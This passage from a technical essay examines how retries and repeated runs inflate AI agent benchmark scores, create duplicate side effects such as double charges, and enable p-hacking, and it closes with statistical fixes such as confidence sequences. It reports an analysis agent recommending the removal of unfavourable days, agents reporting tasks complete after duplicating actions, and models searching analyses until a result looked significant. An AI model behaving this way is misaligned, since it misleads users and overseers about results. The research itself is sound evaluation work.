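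Both sides have a point, and the answer in a particular case usually depends on what makes the loop stop. If it stops when the benchmark's hidden tests pass, the score is pass@k, however the developer presents it. This can happen by accident. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes an agent called Pilot, whose developer uploaded each task's test folder along with the agent. An agent with access to those tests can check its work against the grader any number of times. The developer said the upload was a mistake, and Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited a new one. A loop that stops based on the project's existing tests, tests the agent wrote, or a second model's assessment doesn't have this privileged information.

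The same signal must also be available where people use the agent. SWE-bench draws its issues from 12 popular open-source Python projects, which already have tests that an agent can run. A company's internal code may have few tests, which would give the same loop less feedback. The product may also not include the loop. Martinez and Franch recorded whether each leaderboard entry had a product behind it, but they caution that the product's code may differ from the code that produced the score.

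Readers need to know the maximum number of attempts to compare scores. If a developer says that its agent makes up to five attempts, a reader can compare the score with a rival's pass@5 or ask what the rival would score with the same loop. The reader can do neither if the developer says only "multiple", as Anthropic did for Claude 4. A high maximum also gives a weak checker more chances to accept a wrong answer.

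By these standards, Claude Sonnet 4's 80.2% was a legitimate score for a system that generates and ranks several patches, since it relied on signals that a user could also have. But someone who sent the model a single request should have expected a success rate closer to 72.7%. To reach 80.2%, they would have needed to build the selection software and pay for the extra patches.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a standard record of the software around a model, to accompany any benchmark score. It divides this software into eight components. One covers checkpoints, retries and timeouts, another covers the rules for stopping, and a third covers checks on the agent's output. A useful description of a retry loop needs all three, because a retry limit of five means little to a reader who does not know what counts as a failure.

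They argue for disclosure partly because scores can differ widely between harnesses. On one benchmark of 50 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task (2%) in the OpenCode harness and six (12%) in Cursor. That is a small sample, but other comparisons they cite also found large effects. They note that existing AI laws require some documentation but not a common record of this kind.

### Choosing the best of several runs

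A developer can also make one attempt per task, repeat the whole benchmark, and publish the best score. In the Stockholm experiments, the standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.5 points. The table below shows how far the best score exceeds the agent's true average if scores are normally distributed. The last column gives the chance that the best score beats a single run by an equally good agent.

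| Full runs | Expected excess | Chance of beating an equal rival's single run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 67% |
| 3 | 1.3 points | 75% |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 83% |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 91% |

Averaging five attempts per task reduces this excess but does not remove it. In September 2026, the top four entries on Harbor's *terminal bench 2 1* leaderboard scored between 86.7% and 87.4%, with margins of error of 1.4 to 1.9 points. Scores that also appear on an earlier version of the leaderboard now have margins about twice as wide, probably because the leaderboard switched from showing one standard error to showing a 95% interval. If so, the leader's standard error is about 0.9 points, and submitting the best of five complete evaluations would add about 1 point on average, more than the 0.7-point gap between first and fourth place.

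Harbor's requirements cover the attempts a developer submits but do not mention attempts the developer ran and withheld. The leaderboard can close this gap by running the evaluations itself. According to a note on Terminal-Bench's earlier leaderboard, a member of its team ran the evaluation and verified the results.

Runs often differ by more than chance because developers change prompts and settings between them. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of an agent whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each measurement adds noise of the same size. The version that scores highest will appear about 3.3 points above average, but only half of that lead is real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) identifies the effort level at which Fable 5 performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. This information is useful to customers, but the score at that level is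 likely to be slightly too high if Anthropic used the same runs to choose it.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study this "winner's curse" for developers who search through many prompts or programs. Their method, SIREN, begins after the search has ended. It takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and a set of questions that the search did not use, and then works as follows:

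1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on the first half, and turn the scores into weights that favour the better ones.
3. Apply those weights to the candidates' scores on the second half.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

Within each split, SIREN uses separate questions to set the weights and to grade the result. To get a confidence interval, it randomly reweights the questions 2,000 times, which accounts for chance in both the weights and the final scores without having to repeat the search.

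Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used eleven open-weight models and two search methods, random search and the prompt optimiser DSPy. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of three ways to report a score. Errors are measured against the long-run result of SIREN's own weighting rule, and a positive error means the reported score is above that value.

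| Questions and search method | Winner, scored on the questions that chose it | Winner, scored on held-out questions | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The first column overstates the winner's curse, because SIREN's reference is a weighted average that favors better prompts only slightly, not the score of the winning prompt. Two prompts with accuracies of 40% and 30% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, which gives a score of about 35%. A developer who used the better prompt would get 40%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of the other methods include such differences between rules for choosing or weighting prompts. The gap between the first two columns, 0.7 to 0.9 points, is a better estimate of how much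 the winner's score gains from using the same questions to choose and grade it.

The choice of target can also reverse a conclusion. In one mathematics test, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default prompt. After a DSPy search, the winning prompt scored 21.4% on the questions used to select it and 21.1% on held-out questions, while SIREN gave 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues say that reporting the winner's score here wrongly suggests that the search helped. That is correct under SIREN's weighting, but a developer who planned to use only the winning prompt could reasonably conclude from the held-out score that the search did help. Across all 176 such comparisons, the winner's score agreed with the reference 109 times and SIREN's agreed 167 times, but the same caveat applies to these totals.

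The gentle weights make confidence intervals more reliable when two candidates are almost tied and a few questions can decide which one wins. In simulations, intervals based on picking a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the weighted version.

### What the retries cost

In 2024, leaderboards rarely listed costs. That year, Kapoor, Stroebl and three colleagues at Princeton published *AI Agents That Matter*, which compared three elaborate programming agents, Reflexion, LDB and LATS, with much simpler ones on HumanEval. One simple agent called the model again, up to five times, until its program passed the example tests in the problem description. Another, called "warming", did the same but raised the temperature with each retry. A third began with a cheap model and switched to a more expensive one after each failure.

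Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. HumanEval's problems are short and come with example tests, which suits retry loops, so the result may not extend to long tasks without a clear signal of success. Still, it shows that a complex agent should have to beat a simple one that retries on the same budget.

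Cost figures are now much easier to find. HAL lists the price of each evaluation next to its accuracy and marks the agents that offer the best accuracy for their cost. Kapoor and colleagues found that the most expensive model was among these on only one of nine benchmarks. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one pairing of agent and model cost $1,577 and another $171, but their scores differed by only two points. They also report token counts because prices change quickly; the price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release.

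Terminal-Bench's leaderboard also lists the total cost of each entry. On version 2.1, Fable 5 scored 83.8% for $552.67, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75.7% for $241.45. Two attempts at each task by Luna would therefore cost less than one by Fable 5. Luna would overtake Fable 5 if its second attempts succeeded on more than a third of the tasks it had failed, and if something other than the hidden tests could recognise the right answers. The leaderboard does not include this comparison, but readers can now work out what it would cost.

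These cost totals have limits. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* notes that costs for Terminal-Bench 4.0 cover the whole evaluation and are not adjusted for each model's effort setting. Terminal-Bench left Grok 4.5 out of its cost chart for version 3.0 because of a reporting problem in the software that ran it. The cost of a submitted run also excludes what the developer spent on earlier runs it chose not to submit.

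## Retries by agents in real work

A test harness normally gives each attempt a fresh copy of the task, so a failed attempt wastes only time and money. An agent doing real work has no such reset, so its second attempt starts from whatever the first left behind, which may include a sent email, a charged card or a changed record. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K gives only the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, so it does not account for side effects such as charging a customer twice.

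### When the reply gets lost

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer and the request times out. The request may never have reached the service, the service may have charged the customer but its reply may have been lost, or the request may still be in a queue and the charge will go through later. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. If it sends the request again, the customer pays once in the first case and twice in the other two.

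An action is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a support ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment is not, because a second request adds a second comment. A service can make payments and messages safe to repeat by accepting an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. When a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result without acting again. This works only if the agent sends the key with its first request and reuses it on every retry.

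Agent software often makes retrying easy. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists a plugin for Google's ADK toolkit that retries a failed tool call up to three times, and a similar component for the LangChain framework. It also warns that blind retries can duplicate changes the tool has already made.

### Checking before retrying

The obvious precaution is to check whether an action took effect before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this in a simulated office system with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed updates, half-finished actions and conflicts at three levels. Timeouts alone had a 5%, 20% or 35% chance of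 occurring, depending on the level.

One version of the agent retried immediately after an error. The other first checked whether the action had already taken effect, retried only if it had not, and attached idempotency keys. Each percentage below comes from 25 runs.

| Task and fault level | Success, retry at once | Success, check first | Duplicates, retry at once | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
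| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The success rates don't reflect most of the duplicate actions. At the highest fault level, the agent that retried immediately completed 96% of the invoice tasks but repeated an action in 76% of its runs. The agent that checked before retrying scored 100% on the customer task but repeated an action in 20% of runs. The paper's formal success condition for that task requires an active customer with an activation time but doesn't limit the number of messages sent.

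The comparison probably overstates the benefit of checking, because Mansoor and colleagues told the first agent not to check or use keys, and a stronger model might do both unprompted. The drop in duplicates was statistically significant in four of the six rows.

A separate run on the customer task tested whether the retry itself helped. Retrying at once succeeded about 58% of the time, checking before a retry about 72%, and checking without ever retrying about 80%. Checking without retrying also produced the fewest duplicates, about 20%, compared with 28% for checking and then retrying and 42% for retrying at once. The difference between the two checking versions may be due to chance, but retries showed no benefit in this run.

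### Why a check can miss

A check can detect only what has already happened. Li (2026) studied this limit in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* using Limbo, a set of six simulated services including billing, email and support tickets. Li ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with injected faults and counted every extra action, even if the agent later reversed it, because a second charge had still been made even if it was refunded. The table shows the share of episodes with a duplicate after each fault, omitting one older model with incomplete runs.

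| Fault | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Action done, reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Action done, but the service reports an error | 8% | 47% |
| Request still in the queue, action happens later | 56% | about 70% |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models usually checked whether a request had gone through before retrying, which nearly eliminated duplicates when only the reply was lost. Checking failed when the request was still in the queue, because the agent found nothing and sent the request again, and then both went through. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited, counting from the error, for as long as the service's listings take to update, but the original request had not yet run.

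Li proves that no amount of checking can fully prevent retries from duplicating actions. If the original request is lost for good, the agent must eventually send it again to finish the job. If the request is merely slow and will run after the agent stops waiting, the agent has exactly the same information up to that point, so it also resends the request and the action happens twice. The agent can avoid this only if it knows an upper limit on the delay. When delays in Limbo ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of episodes.

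Double delivery is harder still, because the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check anything. The models had almost identical duplicate rates in these cases, because the outcome depended on whether the service accepted keys.

Agents duplicated actions less often when they had no way to look up past ones. The stronger models' duplicate rate was 13% on services without a lookup, compared with about 30% on services with one. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator. Limbo's operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 simulated minutes, which few real operators could do.

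Li also tested software that silently retried failed requests up to three times before showing the model an error. With this software, the share of episodes in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

### Choosing the right key

Keys worked much better. When Li let every service accept them and changed nothing else, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

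So a model has to recognise which key belongs to the request. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, October 2026) isolates that decision. Each question concerns one of four software tasks: starting an automated build, opening an issue, publishing a release or posting a review comment. The first request has timed out, and a lookup finds no trace of it, though the lookup may be out of date. The model then makes a single choice: retry, stop and call the task complete, wait, or leave the matter unresolved. Questions about keys add the option of retrying with a key. The researchers collected 1,728 decisions, 960 about keys and 768 about the order of the options.

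In the questions about keys, the prompt supplied the original key and explained that reusing it was safe. Most versions also displayed a second key, which gave no protection, and the researchers varied only how they described it. GPT-5.6 Luna made these choices, out of 40 for each description:

| Description of the useless key | Retried safely | Retried unsafely | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
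| No second key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The rules and the correct answer were the same in every row. When the descriptions were reworded, with three new phrasings of each kind, Luna retried safely in 27 of 120 decisions if the useless key was called a recovery key and in 113 of 120 if it was given a neutral name. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reused the right key all 40 times under every original description. The weakness may therefore be specific to Luna, which answered with its reasoning mode off. The four tasks are also artificial.

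Liu and colleagues also show how a score based on outcomes can count a lucky retry as correct. They replayed each decision in three situations: the original request had failed for good, was still running, or had succeeded without the agent seeing it. A retry with the right key works in all three, but one with the wrong key works only if the original request had failed for good. An evaluation that simulated only that situation would give Luna 21 correct decisions out of 40 in the "candidate recovery key" row, although only ten were safe.

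In the questions that tested the order of options, the prompt offered no key, so any retry risked a duplicate. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 still retried in 78% to 99% of decisions when "retry" was second or later in the list. They retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when it was first. Some of these prompts described the evidence as "weak", and none explained the risk of a duplicate, so missing information may partly explain the high rates.

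### Retrying only what is harmless

A more cautious policy is to repeat only requests that cannot change anything. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such a policy in *Knowing When to Stop*, using a coding agent that ran the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B. When a call failed with a connection error or a fault in the version-control program Git, the software made up to two further tries, after pauses of one and two seconds, but it repeated only a short list of simple queries. If an edit failed, it ran a harmless command to check whether the system was responding and left the next step to the agent.

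The researchers compared the agent with and without this policy in 1,120 runs on SWE-bench Verified issues, under six kinds of injected problem. Changes in success rate ranged from −5.9 to +5.0 percentage points, and none was statistically significant.

The retry policy had little chance to help in this experiment. In three of the six conditions, nothing triggered a retry. In a fourth, the agent's working environment went down permanently, so retrying could not restore it. When the outage was temporary, automatic retries restored contact every time, but the agent without them also recovered in all 102 runs by retrying on its own. The estimates are also imprecise. For the Git faults, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 11.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

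### How often calls fail in production

In all of these experiments, the researchers created the faults. The results show what agents do after a fault, but not how often agents encounter faults in real work or how many customers pay twice as a result.

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* gives production error rates for calls to the models themselves. It uses records from more than a thousand customers of Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. These customers use cloud services more than most companies do. In February 2026, 5% of their model calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors came from rate limits, the caps that providers place on how many requests a customer may send. In March the error rate was 2%. Rate limits caused almost a third of those errors, or nearly 8.4 million, which implies more than a billion calls that month. When Datadog (2026) announced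 the report in April, it gave a failure rate of around 5%, although the March figure was lower.

When a provider rejects a call because of a rate limit, it has not acted on the call, so retrying does not create a second payment or message. Retries do add traffic, however, and Datadog warns that many agents retrying at once can turn a brief shortage of capacity into a lasting failure.

Small error rates per call add up over a long task. If an agent makes 50 calls and each has an independent 2% chance of failing, 64% of tasks will have at least one failed call. If the software retries each failed call up to twice, all 50 calls eventually succeed in 99.96% of tasks. Real errors come in bursts, so fewer tasks would have one, but retries would also succeed less often.

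A dashboard that logs only final outcomes would show the 99.96% but not the errors behind it, the delay and cost that retries added, or the system's dependence on them. Datadog publishes error rates for individual calls, but not how often software retried the failed calls or how the tasks ended, so its data cannot show how much retries raise success rates in production.

Such a dashboard would also miss most duplicated actions if it relied on the agent's report. In Li's simulation, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. To find the duplicates, a company would have to use the services' logs to compare the number of charges, messages or records with the number it intended.

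### Repeating an analysis until a result appears

Agents that analyse data can retry without changing the company's records, by choosing other dates, leaving out some users or switching to another measure. But each new analysis is another chance to find a significant result by luck, much like repeated interim looks at the data in a clinical trial.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly assigned users. The agent decides which analyses to run, and fixed code calculates every number it reports. This prevents arithmetic mistakes, but the agent can still choose a misleading calculation. In "a number of sessions", it recommended questionable techniques such as removing the days with unfavourable readings.

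Users sometimes asked for this kind of help. In one prompt, a user asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. In another, a user named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked for valid reasons to remove it. Daley and colleagues report that such prompts occasionally worked. They do not say how many sessions were affected, so their account shows that the behaviour occurs in real work but not how common it is.

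Choosing which days to analyse after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a change to a product has no effect, and a test runs for 14 independent days with equal amounts of data. The chance of a significant result in the change's favour is 2.5%, or about 6% if the analyst always drops the least favourable day. Searching for a good week is worse, because four separate weeks give an 18.5% chance that at least one shows a significant difference in either direction. Searching overlapping seven-day periods would raise that chance further.

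An agent can search across measures or dates in seconds, which once took an analyst hours. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches, for exclusions made after the results were known, and for tests extended after someone saw the results. Staff may still look anywhere when trying to find a fault, but when deciding whether to launch a product, they are supposed to use the measures, success criteria and duration they set before the test began.

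*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeated analysis. The researchers took real outcomes from company and website databases and randomly assigned a fictitious treatment, so its true effect was zero. Eleven models each analysed 240 such experiments. For each experiment, a model had ten rounds to improve its analysis by adjusting for facts known beforehand, such as a customer's past orders. It saw the estimated effect and its significance after every round, and after the last round it told an imaginary product team whether the treatment had worked.

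With a valid analysis, about 5% of these experiments should have looked significant. When the models searched on the complete data, 9.6% to 12.5% did, depending on the model, with an average of 11.1%. This average is well below the 40% expected from ten independent experiments because the ten analyses shared the same outcomes and differed only in their adjustments.

The researchers then divided each experiment into ten batches and made the model fix its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's results. The model could use those results to guide its analysis of later batches, but it could not revise earlier analyses. The false positive rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%, with an average of 6.8%. When the researchers reran the analyses proposed under this rule on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

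Searching caused only part of the excess over 5%. The models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, already gave 7.5% false positives, so searching added about 3.6 points. Luck in the random assignments may explain part of the remaining 2.5 points.

Fixing each analysis first also let every batch count towards the final estimate. In related experiments with a real effect, agents that followed the rule produced confidence intervals 13% to 17% narrower than those from an analysis with no adjustment. The usual safe alternative, which sets some data aside for the search, made the intervals 2% to 7% wider.

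A researcher who uses a language model to label data can also keep rewording the prompt until the labels support a claim. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers publish their full procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, because nobody can tune a prompt on a model that does not exist yet.

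They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none, and the other was about food diaries. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a case produced a false finding, it disappeared on the next model 73.9% of the time for the peer reviews and 72.7% for the food diaries. It persisted in about a quarter of cases, which suggests that successive models share some errors.

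## Retry and stopping rules that keep an estimate valid

Preregistration, clinical stopping boundaries and Meta's rules for A/B tests all require people to commit to a plan before they see results. An evaluator who pays for every attempt may prefer to check results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is not valid under this approach, because its guarantee holds only for a sample size chosen in advance.

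A *confidence sequence* lets an evaluator stop at any point, for any reason, and still report a valid interval. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. Because the 95% applies to all the intervals together, it also covers whichever one the evaluator stops at. Robbins, who described the "unscrupulous experimenter" in 1952, published the idea with Darling in 1967.

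Most of the practical methods are much newer. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) argue for them in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* on the ground that decades of disapproval have hardly reduced peeking. They cite a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. One researcher, who wrote that "it seemed like saving money", recalled testing about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the results each time.

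### Testing a claim by betting against it

Ramdas and colleagues build these methods from a gambling game. Suppose someone claims that an agent succeeds on 50% of its attempts, and a sceptic wants to test the claim. The sceptic starts with one unit of money and, before each attempt, buys a ticket whose payout depends on the result. If the claim is true, the ticket may return at most one unit on average per unit spent.

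A ticket that pays 1.4 for a success and 0.6 for a failure is fair at a 50% success rate, because its average payout is 1. The sceptic reinvests everything each time, so two successes and a failure turn 1 unit into 1.4 × 1.4 × 0.6 ≈ 1.18 units.

If the claim is true, the chance that the sceptic ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. It holds because a game that is fair at every step is also fair on average, whenever the player leaves. If a sceptic who left on reaching 20 units got there more than one time in 20, they would leave with more on average than the one unit they started with, which is impossible in a fair game.

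The sceptic can therefore check after every attempt and reject the 50% claim once the money reaches 20 units, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. If the agent's true rate is 70%, reaching 20 units takes between 36 and 41 attempts on average. The payouts 1.4 and 0.6 are the ratios 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5, which make the money grow fastest over the long run if the true rate is 70%.

The sceptic's running total is an *e-process*, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the claim is true. When a claim covers many possibilities, such as "the agent succeeds at most half of the time", the sceptic plays a separate game against each possibility, using the same attempts in every game, and the e-process is the smallest of the running totals.

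A confidence sequence can be built by imagining one sceptic betting against each success rate from 0% to 100%. After each attempt, the interval consists of the rates whose sceptics have never reached 20 units. The sceptic betting against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the true rate has at least a 95% chance of staying in the interval throughout. Unlike an error-spending function, this method needs no planned end.

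### The price of stopping at will

Howard and colleagues also give a formula that needs no simulated bets. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the half-width after n attempts is

- 0.85 × √{[log log(2n) + 0.72 log(10.4 / α)] / n}

with natural logarithms and α = 0.05 for a 95% guarantee. Their published constant is 1.7, for data that vary about as much as a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1. A success-or-failure outcome varies at most half as much, which halves the constant. At n = 500, the expression in square brackets is 1.93 + 3.84 = 5.78, and the half-width is 9.1 percentage points.

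| Interval at 500 outcomes, success rate near 50% | Half-width | When the evaluator may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval | 4.4 points | At 500 |
| Hoeffding's interval | 6.1 points | At 500 |
| Confidence sequence tuned to 500 outcomes | 6.8 points | At any time |
| Confidence sequence from the formula above | 9.1 points | At any time |
| Confidence sequence from simple error spending | 12.9 points | At any time |

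Allowing an evaluator to stop at will raises the half-width from 4.4 to 9.1 points, but other formulas raise it less. Howard and colleagues advise against their closed formula unless simplicity is vital, and recommend versions that the user tunes to a likely sample size. One of these has a half-width of √{(n + ρ) log[(n + ρ) / (α²ρ)]} / (2n). Setting ρ to 61 minimizes the half-width at about 500 outcomes, where it is 6.8 points. The same ρ gives 16.7 points at 100 outcomes, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary interval. Even with the best ρ for the sample size, an evaluator would need about 1,200 outcomes to reach 4.4 points, compared with 500 for an ordinary interval.

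Part of this extra width is unrelated to stopping. The ordinary interval relies on a normal approximation, whereas these confidence sequences hold exactly at every sample size. Hoeffding's interval, which also holds exactly but only at one fixed sample size, has a margin of 6.1 points at 500 outcomes. Allowing stopping at any time adds only 0.7 points to that margin.

The last row uses a rule from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates claims about the inner workings of neural networks. The rule divides the allowed error among all possible sample sizes, giving size n a share of 6 / (π²n²), and then applies Hoeffding's interval. The formula fits in one spreadsheet cell, but it assigns 61% of the allowed error to the first observation and almost none to the 500th.

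### Stopping a language-model evaluation early

These guarantees depend on what the evaluator knows when making each choice. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a method for testing agents in games with hidden information, assumes that the agent and its opponents stay fixed. The evaluator may use any information from earlier hands to adjust the analysis of the next hand, but may not use the outcomes of that hand's random actions.

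*CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes to large pools of questions whose answers are expensive to grade. A small model supplies a guess at the tested model's score on every question. The method then picks questions to grade one at a time, favouring those where the guess seems likely to be wrong. At each step it computes

- (graded scores so far + guesses for the other questions) / N + (new score − its guess) / (N × q)

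where N is the number of questions in the pool and q is the chance that the method gave the new question of being picked. Dividing by q gives more weight to questions that the method was unlikely to pick, which keeps each step's estimate unbiased. The method stops when its interval is five percentage points wide.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, *CELEUS* needed 3,242 graded answers, compared with 8,144 for an ordinary e-process method. Across three benchmarks, it needed 54% to 62% fewer answers. In a synthetic coverage test, its intervals missed the true value in 2.1% of trials, within the allowed 5%. The intervals from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it in 16.1% because Cer-Eval used the same results to group the questions and to calculate the intervals.

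*CELEUS* would save much less on most agent evaluations, because it reduces grading but needs the tested model's output on every question before it starts. With a coding agent, running the attempts usually costs much more than testing them. *CELEUS* also assumes that each question has one fixed score, so its interval doesn't include the random variation between attempts at the same question.

Small benchmarks face a further limit if the score is meant to apply beyond their own tasks. *CELEUS* allows for this by adding a margin of √[log(80) / 2N] to each side of the interval. For 500 tasks, the margin is 6.6 points, even if the evaluator grades every one. An interval five points wide in total requires a pool of more than 3,500 tasks, and the smallest pool in the experiments had 68,221. The point estimate may also be biased when the evaluation stops, so the guarantee applies to the interval.

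*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes a method for reducing the number of attempts. It uses the records of earlier models to predict which questions will be most informative about a new one. The method assumes that each question has its own chance of a right answer and that answers are independent. Poor predictions make the interval shrink more slowly but do not invalidate it. In simulations with a bank of 500 questions, no rule for choosing questions was best in every case, and picking them at random was often competitive.

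An evaluator who favours some tasks has to correct for it. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, separates the target mix of tasks, which the score should describe, from the mix that the evaluator runs. Each result gets a weight of q / π, where q is the share of that kind of task in the target mix and π is the probability of drawing that kind, which the evaluator set before the draw.

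Suppose the target is half easy tasks and half hard ones, but the evaluator draws a hard one three times out of four. Easy tasks get a weight of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 and hard ones get 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. If the agent always solves the easy tasks and never the hard ones, the plain average is 25% and the weighted average is the correct 50%.

A three-try retry loop gave the same misleading 25% for such an agent earlier, but these weights cannot correct the estimate from its log. They require every kind of task to have a known, nonzero chance of being chosen at every draw. A retry loop instead follows a fixed rule, always retrying a task after a failure until it reaches the cap, and never after a success.

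Hait also shows that keeping a separate valid interval for each of J equally important kinds of task makes the overall interval at least √J times as wide. In a simulation with four kinds of task, a single pooled interval identified the better of two systems after a median of 965 paired comparisons, or 765 with a more efficient sampling plan. The best design with separate intervals needed 4,520, although it checked the results less often.

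### The Bayesian view

Bayesian statistics seems to avoid the problem because the stopping rule doesn't change the estimate. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown success rate p, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the chance of the observed results at each possible rate. Suppose an agent fails a task twice and then solves it. The likelihood is p(1 − p)² whether the evaluator planned exactly three attempts or planned to stop at the first success, so the *posterior*, the updated distribution, is also the same. If the prior treats every rate as equally plausible, the posterior mean is 40% under either plan. By contrast, the unbiased estimate is 1/3 for three planned attempts and zero for a loop that stops at the first success.

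*Knowing When to Stop: Bayesian Optimal Stopping for LLM Evaluations* (Pilditch, 2026) cites this principle as a key reason for using Bayesian methods in optstop, a UK AI Security Institute tool that works with Inspect. The tool stops repeating a question, or testing a whole group of questions, once the posterior is narrow enough. For scores below 1%, the posterior must be one-fifth as wide, because rare successes may not have appeared yet.

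Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 questions or writing tasks and ten repeats. The runs continued past the point where the tool would have stopped, so he could compare the early score with the full one. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and the two scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average. Because both scores include the trials before the stop, the small difference shows that the later trials changed the score little, but it doesn't show that either score is accurate.

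He says the tool guarantees the width of an interval but not how often it contains the true value. In a separate simulation, intervals with a nominal 94% chance of containing the true value did so about 80% of the time. The tool also relies on questions being in random order, and Inspect does not shuffle them by default.

The Bayesian argument holds for retries only if every attempt stays in the log. If the log keeps only the final success from the example above and an analyst treats it as one success in one attempt, the posterior mean is 67% instead of 40%.

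The answer also depends on the prior. In simulations, the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder found that Bayesian odds remain accurate under optional stopping. When the odds reached 10 to 1, the favoured hypothesis was about ten times as likely as the alternative. But Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis assumed. In *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) responded by fixing the true effect at one plausible value. When they stopped on reaching odds of 10 to 1, the stated odds were on average clearly higher than the real ones.

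Many analysts use a standard prior that nobody literally believes. In De Heide and Grünwald's example, maize normally grows to two metres, and a common default prior gives a new fertiliser a more than one in 20 chance of adding at least six metres. They conclude that only someone whose prior closely matches their real beliefs can ignore the stopping rule.

The same thing happens in a retry loop with a cap of three attempts. Suppose the analyst's prior treats all success rates as equally likely. If the tasks really are spread that way, the posterior means average the correct 50%. If every task instead has a 50% chance of success, they average 53.3%, and if the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, they average 43.3%. With three planned attempts per task, the average is 50% in all three cases, so the bias comes from combining a wrong prior with a stopping rule.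 A hierarchical model like optstop's reduces this bias by estimating the spread of task difficulty from the data, if it assumes roughly the right shape for that spread.

With Jeffreys' prior, a popular default, the estimate does depend on the stopping rule, because the prior itself depends on how the experiment will end. De Heide and Grünwald point out that this prior no longer adds up to 100% when sampling stops after a fixed number of successes. After two failures and a success, the posterior mean is 28.6% if the loop stops on success, but 37.5% if the evaluator planned three attempts.

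### Why the log has to be complete

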